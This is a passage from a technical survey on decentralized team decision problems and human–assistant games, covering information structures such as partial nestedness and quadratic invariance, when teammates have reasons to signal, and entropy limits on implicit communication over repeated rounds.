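Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (*Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, 2020) study teams in which one member sees everything the other sees and does, but not the reverse. The better-informed member can reduce everything they have seen to a belief about the world, while the other needs a belief about that belief. For example, the assistant might think there is a 70% chance that the cook is nearly sure about the stock and a 30% chance that the cook has doubts. Xie and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies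 depends only on these two beliefs. If the human is never uncertain, the assistant's belief about the human's belief becomes an ordinary belief about θ, and the result reduces to the earlier ones for assistance games.

Xie and colleagues also extend the modified update to this wider class. Their fastest algorithm improves one pair of policies at a time and can update the value of a situation in polynomial time. The number of possible histories still grows exponentially with the length of the task, but the algorithm can limit it by keeping only the last few steps. They tested it on a standard problem in which two agents listen at two doors and try not to open the one with a tiger behind it. In the ten-step version, keeping seven steps was enough to find the optimal value, 37.5, in 2.3 seconds. Another of their algorithms, which stores values that apply to all beliefs, took 491.5 seconds. When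 the fast algorithm kept only one step, its lower bound on the optimal value, 35.19, was above its upper bound, 35.05, so the two could not both be correct.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to chains of any length, in which each member knows everything the members below it know. In a line of self-driving vehicles, for example, each vehicle passes its data to the one behind. At each step, the planner chooses an action for the least informed member first and then moves up the chain. When it reaches a member, it has already fixed what everyone below will do, so it can choose the best action separately for each thing that member might know. Malik and colleagues use the same order when they fix the assistant's plan before the human's response.

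A planner that chooses all the members' rules together takes doubly exponential time. With the new order, each step takes time proportional to the number of situations the planner has to consider. Peralez and colleagues find that this number can still grow exponentially with the length of the task, although the planner can merge situations that lead to the same decisions.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 model of agents that decide what to tell each other still divides information into common and private parts. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out that team members do not always have common information that a planner can use. Without it, finding even an approximately optimal solution to a Dec-POMDP is hard in general.

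### When the assistant also has private information

An assistant often knows things the human does not, such as what it found in a file the human has never opened, so the human no longer knows what the assistant believes. To predict how the assistant will interpret an action, the human has to guess what it has seen, and the assistant has to take that guess into account. Xie and colleagues note that when the less informed member also makes private observations, both members' policies have to depend on their histories again.

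*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* proves that finding the best policies for two team members is NP-hard even if each learns, with a one-step delay, everything the other saw, because they still have to act on different information in the meantime.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which both the human and the assistant may have private information. These games are as general as two-agent Dec-POMDPs, so finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard. Because the assistant may have private information, it can have a reason to signal to the human, and it may do so by hiding something.

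In their example, a human wants to install CUDA, a software package for programming graphics processors. Only some of its ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the human's other software. The human sees a list of the available versions, while the assistant knows which are compatible and can remove versions from the list. Suppose five are available and one of them is compatible. A human who picks at random from the five succeeds 20% of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the human always succeeds. When the assistant has no other way to tell the human which versions are compatible, every optimal pair of policies requires it to remove some.

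A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Someone who saw only that the assistant had removed four versions might conclude the opposite. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair never makes the human less informed, if one judges the assistant's whole policy rather than its individual actions.

If the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair hides nothing, even when one judges each action separately. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing.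 The best assistant turns logging on, which reveals its own failures, because the human then runs the experiment only after a success and the pair earns 0.5 on average.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products before the human chooses. The human then usually picks the remaining product that looks best to them. When the assistant saw no numbers, each product it hid lowered the average reward. When it saw more numbers, it was worth hiding more products, but hiding too many lowered the reward because the human could no longer use what they knew about the hidden ones.

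If the assistant can freely tell the human what it knows, it no longer needs to hide anything. If the human and the assistant share all their private information, the game becomes a POMDP. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, and probably easier than solving Dec-POMDPs.

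## Information structures that remove the reason to signal

In some teams, nobody can gain by signaling, and a designer can often find the best policies without searching through codes. Control theorists have identified several information structures with this property. The assistance game has none of these structures, but it differs from the central one in only one respect.

### Static teams

Suppose the assistant works in another room and has to choose between stock and dressing without seeing the human's vegetable. The assistant can't learn anything from the human's first move, so the human should always start with the onion and the assistant should always heat stock. They earn 3.4 on average. This team is static, because no member's action affects what another member observes.

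In 1962, Radner proved that person-by-person optimal policies in a static team are also team-optimal if the cost is smooth and is convex in all the members' actions taken together. Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, sketch a proof. Take a person-by-person optimal pair γ* and any other pair γ, and let both members shift their policies a little way from γ* toward γ. Because the team is static, the expected cost J is convex along this path. Therefore

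J(γ) − J(γ*) ≥ the slope of J at γ* in the direction of γ.

If the cost is smooth, this slope is the sum of two slopes, one from changing only the human's policy and one from changing only the assistant's. Neither is negative, because neither the human nor the assistant can lower the cost alone. So the cost of γ is at least that of γ*.

The proof requires the cost to be smooth. Suppose two people hang shelves at heights a and b, and the cost is |a − b| + 0.1(a² + b²). This cost is convex, but it has a sharp crease where a equals b. If both shelves are at 1, the cost is 0.2, and moving either shelf alone leaves the crease and raises the cost. Moving both shelves to 0 would reduce the cost to 0.

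Radner's theorem is most useful in linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) teams, which have linear observations, quadratic costs and Gaussian random quantities. In a static LQG team, the best response to a linear policy is also linear. A designer can therefore solve for a pair of linear policies that are best responses to each other, and the theorem guarantees that no nonlinear pair does better.

One change makes Witsenhausen's problem with the two desks static. Suppose the assistant can't see the desk the human set, but gets a smudged note of the human's favorite height, with the same amount of noise as before. If the human sets λ times the favorite height and the assistant responds as well as possible, the cost at k = 0.2 and σ = 5 is

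(1 − λ)² + (25/26)λ².

This has a single minimum of 0.490, at λ ≈ 0.51. A designer who starts from any linear pair and improves one policy at a time will approach it, whereas the original problem had three linear pairs where such a search could stop. The static version is therefore easier to solve, but its solution is worse than the best known staircase in the original problem, which achieves about 0.167. It is worse because the human can no longer make the assistant's job easier.

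A static structure is not enough by itself. If the members choose from finite lists, their problem is not convex and, as Tsitsiklis and Athans showed, can be NP-hard. Witsenhausen even showed in 1988 that one can rewrite almost any team with a fixed order of moves as a static team. The trick is to treat the assistant's observation y as pure noise, and then weight each outcome by how much more likely the human's action would have made it. In his counterexample, the weight is

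exp(x₁y − x₁²/2),

where x₁ is the state after the human's correction. The human's action now sits in an exponent, and as Mahajan and Yüksel point out, the resulting cost is not convex.

### Partially nested teams

Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, extended Radner's result to teams whose members do affect each other's observations. They required that anyone affected by an earlier action also know what the earlier actor knew. If I_i stands for what member i knows when acting, the condition is

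if i's action affects what j observes, then I_i ⊆ I_j.

This is partial nestedness, and some authors call such structures quasi-classical. Ho and Chu proved that LQG teams with this structure have linear optimal policies.

The proof works by subtraction. Suppose a cook reads an oven thermometer and adjusts the dial, which changes the temperature by u. The assistant later reads a second thermometer, which shows

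y = x + u + v,

where x is the temperature before the adjustment and v is noise. If the assistant also saw the cook's reading and knows the cook's policy, it can calculate u and subtract it. What remains is x + v, which depends only on nature. The assistant ends up with the same information whatever policy the cook follows, so the cook has no reason to adjust the dial for the assistant's benefit. As *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) puts it, partial nestedness "eliminates the incentive to signal". The team is equivalent to a static one, and Radner's theorem applies.

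An assistant that already knows what the human wants and sees every instrument the human sees forms a partially nested team with the human, even if both are still quite uncertain about the world.

Partial nestedness is a stricter condition than a designer always needs. Mahajan and Yüksel (2010), in *Measure and cost dependent properties of information structures*, relax it by taking probabilities and costs into account. Suppose an early member sees a quantity x through two layers of noise. A late member sees x through only one of those layers, and also sees the early member's action u₁. They choose u₁ and u₂ to minimize

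E[(x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁²].

The late member doesn't know what the early member saw, so the team is not partially nested. But the early member's reading is only a noisier version of the late member's, so it contains nothing worth signaling. Linear policies are optimal here, and the early member's best policy is to do nothing, because the late member can cancel any u₁, leaving only the penalty for it.

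To prove results like this, Mahajan and Yüksel give the late member the missing information, solve the resulting partially nested problem, and check that the members can carry out the solution without the added information. *Dynamic Teams and Decentralized Control Problems with Substitutable Actions* (2016) uses a related expansion of the information structure for teams in which one member's action can substitute for another's.

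An assistant rarely knows more about a person's preferences than the person does, but the relaxed condition can hold for part of θ. If the assistant knows which dish the human wants and lacks only their taste in music, the missing information doesn't affect what it should cook, so the human has no reason to signal it.

### Quadratic invariance

For control problems that run indefinitely, designers often look only for the best linear controller. Let the matrix K describe how the members turn measurements into actions, and let G describe how their actions affect later measurements. A zero in K means that a member cannot use a particular measurement. Let S be the set of controllers with zeros in all the required places. Rotkowitz and Lall showed in 2006 that the search is convex if

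KGK ∈ S for every K in S,

a condition called quadratic invariance.

K is hard to optimize directly because it appears inside a matrix inverse in the formula for the system's overall behavior. For a stable system, replacing K with the variable Q = −K(I − GK)⁻¹ removes the inverse and makes the cost convex. The required zeros in K usually turn into complicated constraints on Q, but under quadratic invariance Q only has to have the same zeros as K. *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011) gives the resulting convex problem.

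The product KGK describes a path from a measurement to an action, through the system to another measurement, and on to a second action. Under quadratic invariance, if a measurement can influence a member's action along this path, the member must also be allowed to use that measurement directly. Signaling relies on the indirect path, so it is of no use when the member can use the measurement directly. Mahajan and colleagues report that quadratic invariance is equivalent to partial nestedness in problems where both are well defined.

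When members share measurements with delays, the condition is that information travels between any two members at least as fast as the effects of their actions. Mahajan and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which disturb one another at the speed of sound, so any faster communication link is enough. The condition assumes that messages take the quickest route through the network. Time spent processing measurements makes it easier to satisfy, because two members have to process a signal sent through the system, while only one has to process a direct message.

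Quadratic invariance applies to many measures of cost, including worst-case ones. It yields the best linear controller, but outside LQG problems a nonlinear one may do better.

Guarantees are much weaker without such a condition. In *An approximate solution to the decentralized two-controller infinite-horizon scalar LQG problem*, Park and Sahai (2013) study two controllers that regulate a single number indefinitely and never share what they see. The best linear controllers can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. The best strategy from some simple families, including ones that signal by rounding, is always within a factor of 6 million of the optimum. Park and Sahai believe the real gap is far smaller.

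### Sharing one step late

Members can also remove the reason to signal by sharing information with a short delay. In one-step delayed sharing, each member learns everything the others saw and did at the previous step. If an action takes a step to affect what anyone observes, the others already know the information behind it when they see its effects, so a signal would tell them nothing new. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (2012) describes one version, in which neighbors share their measurements this way, as a special case of partial nestedness with no signaling incentive.

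The members must not see each other's current actions before choosing their own. Suppose the human tells the assistant after every dinner which dish they had wanted. The human would still have a reason to signal, because the assistant sees the vegetable before choosing a preparation and hears about the dish only afterward. If both chose at the same time, each evening would be a static team. In an ordinary assistance game θ never changes, so the assistant would learn it fully from a single report after the first step.

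With longer delays in sharing information, one agent can observe the effects of another's action before receiving the information that action was based on. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* describes extending static team theory to these cases as an open challenge, partly because of a counterexample by Varaiya and Walrand.

Long delays are harmless when the late information did not affect anything the others observed. In one of Liu and colleagues' sharing schemes, a single member controls the state and shares everything immediately, while the others report their observations several steps late. The scheme is partially nested because the late members' actions do not affect the state. So a human whose actions affect what the assistant sees has to share promptly, while an assistant that only gives advice and does not change the state could report late.

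### Beliefs that do not depend on policies

The assistant's belief after seeing an onion depends on which policy it thinks the human follows, so a planner must track past policies while choosing future ones.

A team has strategy-independent common beliefs if past policies never matter in this way. Let c be the common information, s the state and p the members' private information. The condition is

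P(s, p | c, g) = P(s, p | c, g′)

for any two past sets of policies, g and g′, that could have led to c. An assistant whose only evidence about what the human should eat is an allergy test has beliefs of this kind, because the human's policy has no influence on the result. Watching the human cook would usually destroy the property.

Liu and colleagues connect this condition to partial nestedness. In their strict version of partial nestedness, a member affected by an action must know both the action and the information it was based on. They prove that strictly nested teams have strategy-independent common beliefs, under some further conditions on what members observe and share. Conversely, if a team has such beliefs and its members never forget what they saw and did, it is strictly nested, except on events of probability zero.

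The strict version matters because a member who knows the information behind an action, but not the action itself, has to infer the action from the actor's policy, so the member's belief depends on that policy. Liu and colleagues handle such teams by adding the missing actions to the shared information. This doesn't change the best achievable reward, and they give an efficient way to convert the solution into one for the original team.

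Partial nestedness makes the problem convex in LQG teams. In discrete teams, even when beliefs don't depend on strategies, the planner must still solve a static team problem at every step, and each of these problems can be NP-hard.

### Where the assistance game fails the test

Testing a game with many steps for partial nestedness means treating each team member at each step as a separate decision maker and checking every influence between them. The human's actions affect what the human sees later, but the human still knows θ and remembers the past. The assistant also remembers what it knew when it acted. The assistant's actions affect what the human sees too, and the human knows everything the assistant knows.

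The test fails only for the human's influence on the assistant. The assistant sees the human's action and knows the state and history behind it, but it does not know θ, which the action also depended on, so the human has a reason to signal.

A linear version of the game also fails quadratic invariance. Suppose the human measures only θ and the assistant measures only the effect of the human's action. Let k_H and k_A be how strongly each responds, and g the strength of the effect. Then KGK contains the entry

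k_A · g · k_H

in the position for the assistant's response to θ. The information structure requires a zero there, because the assistant cannot see θ.

Three changes to the game would remove the reason to signal:

- **Reveal θ.** The kitchen pair then earns 5 every evening. If both members also see the full state of the world, only an MDP remains, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **Hide the effects of the human's action until the assistant has acted.** The pair then earns 3.4. Hiding only the action is not enough, because a chopped tomato on the board shows what the human did.
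- **Add a separate channel** that is good enough to make signaling pointless.

A designer who can't make the first two changes can still use them to bound the team-optimal reward. It is at least 3.4, because the assistant could always ignore what it sees, and at most 5, because knowing θ could never hurt it. The actual value is 4.6. Mahajan and colleagues describe the same approach for linear controllers, where the nearest larger and smaller quadratically invariant sets bound the solution.

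The effect of the third change depends on how reliably the assistant hears the human. Suppose the human says the name of the dish without losing any reward, and the assistant hears it correctly with probability q. If the human always starts with the onion and the assistant trusts what it hears, they earn 1 + 4q. If the human signals with the vegetables, they earn 4.6 however well the assistant hears. The human therefore has no reason to signal with the vegetables once q exceeds 0.9.

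This noisy channel does not make the game partially nested, because the assistant still doesn't know θ for certain. With q = 0.95, the human has no reason to signal when the right preparation is worth 4. If it were worth more than 8, the human should start signaling again, because the occasional misheard word would then reduce the payoff more than starting with the tomato would.

Even a perfectly clear channel can leave a reason to signal if using it lowers the payoff. Suppose the assistant always hears correctly, but each announcement reduces the payoff by c. A human who announces the dish every evening averages a payoff of 5 − c. A human who speaks only on salad evenings averages 5 − 0.4c, provided the assistant takes silence to mean soup. Silence is then a signal too, and it works only if both members use the same code. If c is above 1, the human should stop making announcements and signal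 with the vegetables instead.

### When members choose what to share

Liu and colleagues' 2026 model, in which agents can share information but incur a penalty for doing so, covers choices like this one. Liu and colleagues classify each problem by what the agents know before any of this optional sharing.

If that initial structure is nonclassical, finding a nearly optimal set of policies is PSPACE-hard in general. The proof gives a hard POMDP to one member of a team of three. The other two see the state fairly well and could help by sharing what they see, but sharing anything carries a penalty of 1, while the whole task yields a reward of at most ½. A good team therefore shares nothing, and the first member has to solve the POMDP alone. The structure is nonclassical because one helper affects what the other sees, but this has no effect on the reward. So the difficulty in the proof comes from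 hidden states and the penalty for communicating, not from signaling. The hard cases are also not assistance games, because no member knows the hidden state exactly.

A partially nested structure can become hard again if the members' choice of what to share depends on their private information. To prove this, Liu and colleagues build a problem in which each of two members makes a private observation and then picks one of two older observations to send. The loss depends on what both members saw and what both picked, so minimizing it means solving an NP-hard static team problem. The cook who speaks only on salad evenings also chooses what to share based on private information.

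Liu and colleagues therefore require members to decide what to share using only common information, though the message itself may contain private information. For example, a human could follow a rule to name the dish every Friday, but could not decide to speak because the dish is salad.

Their positive result also requires several other conditions:

- Different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different observations for the team as a whole.
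- Leaving out any one member, the others' observations must still distinguish any two beliefs about the state.
- Members must not use or share past actions that had no effect on the state, because sharing such an action can give it an influence it did not have before.
- The static team problem at each step must be solvable in polynomial time.

The problem can be PSPACE-hard without the second condition and NP-hard without the third. The last condition assumes away a hard part of the problem. Liu and colleagues call it minimal because even a one-step team problem needs some special structure to be solved efficiently.

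Under these conditions, they prove that planning to any fixed accuracy takes quasi-polynomial time for eight sharing schemes, including one-step delayed sharing. Quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Most of the schemes need further structure, such as a reward that sums separate terms for each member.

An ordinary assistance game does not qualify, because its initial structure is nonclassical and it fails the requirement on what the other members observe. It fails that requirement because two beliefs that differ only about θ predict the same observations for the assistant when the human's actions are held fixed. Giving the assistant independent evidence about θ, even if noisy, could satisfy the requirement on observations, but the structure would still be nonclassical.

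*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) studies the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) version. If the members fix their sharing schedule in advance and the structure stays partially nested, the optimal policies are linear, and a designer can compute them by solving a sequence of matrix equations. As in the discrete case, this result requires excluding shared actions that don't affect the system. If such actions are allowed, the optimal policy can be nonlinear or may not exist.

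An optimum may not exist. Suppose the human can turn a dial whose only effect is to reduce the reward by the square of its setting, and the assistant sees the setting exactly. If the human sets the dial to εθ for some small positive ε, the assistant learns θ perfectly. A smaller ε always reduces the reward less, but at ε = 0 the assistant learns nothing, so no choice of ε is best.

Members who share everything still face a hard POMDP if none of them can see the full state, as when neither the cook nor the assistant knows whether the stock is still good.

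Liu and colleagues' experiments also show that more sharing does not always help a learning algorithm. They trained two-member teams on two standard test problems, with one-step delayed sharing as the baseline. In the ten-step tiger problem, teams scored 3.31 at baseline and 3.87 with full sharing. In a ten-step task on a three-by-three grid, full sharing lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.15, while optional sharing with a penalty of 0.01 per item raised it to 1.03, after subtracting the penalties. Information shared without a penalty can't reduce the best achievable score, because members can ignore it, so the low score with full sharing must come from the algorithm's failure to find good policies.

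The table matches each structure to an assistance setting that would have it.

| Structure | Why nobody needs to signal | What the designer gains | Matching assistance setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Actions don't affect what others observe | Person-by-person optimal policies are team-optimal if the cost is smooth and convex | The assistant acts without seeing the human's work |
| Partially nested | Whoever sees an action's effects knows what the actor knew | Linear policies are optimal in LQG teams | The assistant knows θ and sees whatever the human sees |
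| Quadratically invariant | Information travels at least as fast as the effects of actions | A convex search for the best linear controller | The human's information reaches the assistant no later than the effects of the human's actions |
| One-step delayed sharing | The reasons for an action arrive by the time its effects do | The guarantees of partial nestedness | Both act at the same moment, and the human then reports what they knew |
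| Strategy-independent common beliefs | Policies don't change what the common information implies | Planning without keeping track of past policies | The assistant learns about θ only from evidence the human's policy can't influence |
| Ordinary assistance game | The reason to signal remains | None of these guarantees | The assistant sees the human's action but not θ |

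## When signaling is free, or can be spread over many rounds

In some assistance games, the designer can find the best pair of policies quickly even though the human has a reason to signal. This happens when every preference has its own signal that loses no reward, or when the human and the assistant play so many rounds that the human can spread each message over several of them.

### Two shapes built from blocks

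Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a human and an assistant build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places the third block, and the assistant places the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward, and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

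| | Wide shape, assistant builds at the side | Wide shape, assistant builds on top | Tall shape, assistant builds at the side | Tall shape, assistant builds on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human builds at the side | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Human builds on top | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants the wide shape builds at the side. One who wants the tall shape can place its two blocks in either order, and so picks at random. Let b be the probability that the assistant initially gives to the wide shape. When a literal assistant sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

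b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is below 1 even if the assistant assumes a perfectly rational human. More generally, suppose an action is best for two preferences, one with k best actions and the other with m. The literal assistant's belief in the first preference then cannot exceed mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

After a block at the side, the assistant should complete the wide shape only if its belief that the human wants that shape is at least 1/2, which requires b to be at least 1/3. If b is 0.2, a block at the side raises the belief only to 1/3, so the assistant builds on top, which completes the tall shape. A block on top makes the assistant certain that the human wants the tall shape, so it builds at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A human who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it with either move.

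A pragmatic assistant expects the human to think about how a literal assistant would respond. For the tall shape, the human should build on top, because a literal assistant would then know the shape, while a block at the side might lead it to finish the wide shape by mistake. For the wide shape, the human should build at the side, because a block on top would be an error. An assistant that expects this policy knows the shape after one block, whatever its prior. The pair earns 2 for either shape, as much as if the assistant had known from the start.

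This reasoning works only if the human believes the literal assistant sometimes makes mistakes. With b at 0.2, a literal assistant that never made mistakes would complete the tall shape every time, and the human would have no reason to prefer one block to the other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore assume an assistant that picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 1, a human who wants the wide shape expects 0.68 from building at the side and −0.24 from building on top. A human who wants the tall shape expects 1.32 from building at the side and 1.76 from building on top.

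### A free signal for every preference

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions. First, when the human responds to a slightly noisy literal assistant, no action is a best choice for more than one preference. Second, each of these best choices still lets the pair earn as much as it could if the assistant knew θ.

They prove that one round of this reasoning then gives a team-optimal pair. The human's action reveals θ, the assistant responds as if someone had told it θ, and for every preference the pair earns the full-information reward, which is the most any pair can earn. The result also covers tasks with many steps, because only an MDP remains after the first action.

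Once the designer has the full-information values, the algorithm's running time is proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_A|. With 20 preferences, 20 human actions and 10 assistant actions, that is about 4,000 steps, even though the assistant has 10²⁰ possible policies. The algorithm also checks whether the game is action-separable and stops if it is not.

Many games fail the check. The kitchen game fails because using the tomato to signal salad always loses 1, and the games in the NP-hardness proof fail because they have fewer human actions than preferences. If one action is best for several preferences, the assistant learns only part of θ, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case open.

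The algorithm can also miss a free code. In the two-button game, a literal human presses at random whatever θ is, so a literal assistant learns nothing and the human has no reason to prefer either button. The algorithm therefore stops, even though two perfect codes exist. It succeeds with the blocks because a literal human has less choice with one shape than with the other, and this difference singles out one code. A designer can find free codes more directly by listing the actions that lose nothing for each preference and giving every preference a different action from its list. A computer can solve this matching problem in polynomial time, but the human and the assistant then have to agree on the assignment.

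The assistant's certainty also depends on a nearly perfect human. Suppose b is 0.2, the literal assistant has β = 1, and the human's choices follow the same kind of formula. If the human's β is also 1, a block at the side raises a pragmatic assistant's belief in the wide shape only to 31%, so it still builds the wrong shape. If the human's β is 5, the belief rises to 71%. Making the literal assistant more reliable weakens the signal, because the human has less to gain from it. When the literal assistant's β rises from 1 to 10, the advantage of building at the side for the wide shape falls from 0.92 to about 0.003. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculating beliefs in the block example, which doesn't show whether people would choose this way.

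### Signaling a fixed preference once

If no free signal exists, the human may still be able to spread one signal over several rounds and benefit from it for a long time. Suppose a cook wants the same one of 20 dishes every evening and can start only with onions or tomatoes. Over five evenings, these choices allow 32 patterns, enough to identify the dish. From the sixth evening on, the assistant always makes the right preparation, and the cook can start with whichever vegetable is best.

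The pair may lose some reward on the first five evenings, but the average loss over a thousand evenings is tiny. The same approach works for repeated versions of the games in the NP-hardness proof. The designer doesn't have to decide which preferences should share an action, because each preference can have its own sequence of actions. But the approach works only if the task repeats, early mistakes do no lasting damage, and the discount factor is close to 1.

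If θ changes every evening, the human has to keep signaling. The pair can then do better by encoding the values of θ for many evenings together, provided the human already knows what they will want on later evenings.

### Matching coins

Economists have studied this kind of repeated signaling since the early 2000s. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) models a repeated game in which one player sees all future states of nature and communicates with a teammate who sees only the past. Both players' actions affect their shared payoff. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, calls this the first such model in which sending information can lower the payoff.

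*Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a game in which a fair coin is tossed every round. Just before each toss, the human and the assistant both name a side, and they win the round if both are right. The human knows the whole sequence of tosses in advance. The assistant sees each toss and the human's guess only afterward. If the human always names the correct side, the assistant learns nothing about later tosses and the pair wins half the time.

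The human can do better by sometimes naming the wrong side to tell the assistant about later tosses. In a simple code, the pair divides the tosses into blocks of two. The human uses the first guess in each block to announce the second toss of the next block, and the assistant names that side for both tosses of the next block. They always win the second toss of a block. They win the first only if it matches both the side the assistant is naming and the side the human is announcing, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, they win 5/8 of the tosses.

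Blocks of three work better. The assistant names the more common side of the block in all three rounds. Three quarters of the time, one toss differs from the other two, and the pair will lose that round whatever the human does. The human can therefore use their guess in that round to signal the more common side of the next block without losing anything. If all three tosses are the same, the human signals with the third guess, which is still right half the time. The assistant sees the tosses afterward, so it can tell which guess was the message.

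| Policy | Rounds won |
|---|---|
| No signaling | 50% |
| Blocks of two | 62.5% |
| Blocks of three | 70.8% |
| Limit for all codes | 81.07% |

### One inequality in place of a list of policies

The limit of 81% comes from a general condition on what the pair can achieve. Let X be the state in a typical round, A the human's action and B the assistant's action. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X, A | B) is the average uncertainty that remains about the state and the human's action for someone who knows the assistant's action. As Wittur explains, Gossner and colleagues proved that a pair can achieve a given set of long-run frequencies for X, A and B exactly when the frequencies satisfy an inequality of this kind:

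H(X, A | B) ≥ H(X).

Over n rounds, the states determine the human's actions, so the states and actions together contain n · H(X) bits, the same as the states alone. The assistant's next action depends only on earlier rounds, so each new round adds at most H(X, A | B) bits on average to the information in those rounds. The n rounds must total n · H(X) bits, so the condition that H(X, A | B) is at least H(X) is necessary.

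In the coin game, let w be the share of rounds the pair wins. For a given guess by the assistant, the toss and the human's guess can combine in four ways, and the pair wins in only one of them. The uncertainty is largest when the other three are equally likely, so the inequality requires

−w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w) + (1 − w) log₂ 3 ≥ 1.

The largest w that satisfies it is about 0.8107, the value that Finch gives.

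Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, rewrite the condition as

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B).

The right side is the information that the assistant's action contains about the current state. The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the human's action once the state and the assistant's action are known, which limits how much information the human can send. At the optimum in the coin game, the assistant guesses right 87% of the time, which takes 0.45 bits of information per round. The human sends 0.13 of those bits in rounds that are lost anyway because the assistant guesses wrong. The human sends the other 0.33 bits in rounds that the assistant guesses right, by deliberately guessing wrong in about 7% of them.

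The inequality also makes the designer's problem convex. Conditional entropy is concave, so a weighted average of two sets of frequencies has a conditional entropy at least as high as the same weighted average of their conditional entropies. H(X) stays the same because nature fixes how often each state occurs. So if two sets of frequencies satisfy the inequality, every weighted average of them does too. The average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

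The two-button game was not convex because each member mixed the two codes independently, so their choices often didn't match. With many rounds, the pair can use one code for half of the rounds and the other code for the rest, which averages the two codes' frequencies exactly. A shared coin would also allow this in a single round, but the designer would then have to search the blends of all the deterministic pairs of policies, of which there may be exponentially many. Over many rounds, a single inequality replaces the list of policy pairs. In the coin game, the designer only has to choose eight frequencies, one for each combination of X, A and B.

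### The need for foresight and long codes

To reach the limit, Cuff and Zhao divide the rounds into long blocks. The human and the assistant agree in advance on a list of action sequences for the assistant. In each block, the human looks ahead, picks a sequence from the list that suits the next block, and sends its number through small deviations. At the optimal rate for the coin game, the list for a block of 100 rounds would have more than 35 trillion sequences. Nobody could memorize such a list, but the simple code with blocks of three achieves two thirds of the possible gain over not signaling.

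Cuff and Zhao also consider a harder game in which the assistant sees only the human's guesses, never the tosses or the score. The limit is still 81%, but the pair needs a different code because the assistant can no longer compare the guesses with the tosses to find out which guesses were messages.

Signaling across rounds requires the human to know something about later rounds in advance. If the tosses are independent and the human learns each one only just before guessing, nothing the human did earlier can help the assistant, and the pair again wins half the time. If the assistant moves after the human, as in the kitchen, the pair can still signal within each round. But when the dishes are independent and the human knows only the current one, each evening is a separate one-round game, and repeating it does not make the best policies easier to find.

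Foresight would help a little in the kitchen. Suppose the human knows the menu for many dinners, chops the first vegetable for each of them in advance, and leaves them in order for the assistant. The assistant can then look at the whole row before preparing anything. Cuff and Zhao's condition for this case is

H(A) ≥ I(X; A, B).

With the kitchen's rewards, the best average reward is about 4.66, compared with 4.6 when the pair treats each evening separately. The human starts with the tomato for 27% of dinners instead of 40%, and the assistant makes the wrong preparation for about 2% of dinners. The assistant can no longer infer salad from that evening's tomato alone, because the human spreads the message over the whole row of dinners.

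Signaling in both directions helps when the human and the assistant each know something the other doesn't. In another of Finch's games, the coin has four equally likely sides. The human knows whether each toss will be odd or even, and the assistant knows whether it will be in the lower or upper half. Without signaling, they can win at most half the rounds, by each using an agreed rule to guess what the other knows from what they know themselves. With a simple code, both use one round to signal what they know about the next two, which they then win. This code wins 69% of the rounds overall, and the best codes win close to 73%.

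All these results assume that states and payoffs don't depend on earlier rounds, but in real tasks they often do, as when yesterday's leftovers affect today's dinner. Wittur studies payoffs that depend on two consecutive rounds, including a case in which nature responds to past actions. Similar entropy conditions still limit what the pair can achieve, but Wittur's proof that meeting them is enough covers only certain kinds of frequencies.

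### Sending a message through a control system

A system that runs for a long time can also carry a message in small pieces. When Chen and Gunduz's controller sends a message through the system it regulates, it adds a signal s_t to its usual optimal input, −Kx_t, where x_t is the state that the controller and the observer both see exactly. The observer knows the matrices A and B that describe the system and can subtract everything it could have predicted:

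x_{t+1} − (A − BK)x_t = Bs_t + w_t.

Only the signal and the system's own noise, w_t, remain. This is an ordinary noisy channel, for which engineers already have good codes.

Suppose the system has one dimension and the size of the input is not penalized. The capacity, meaning the highest rate at which the controller can send messages reliably, is then

½ log₂(1 + D/J*) bits per step,

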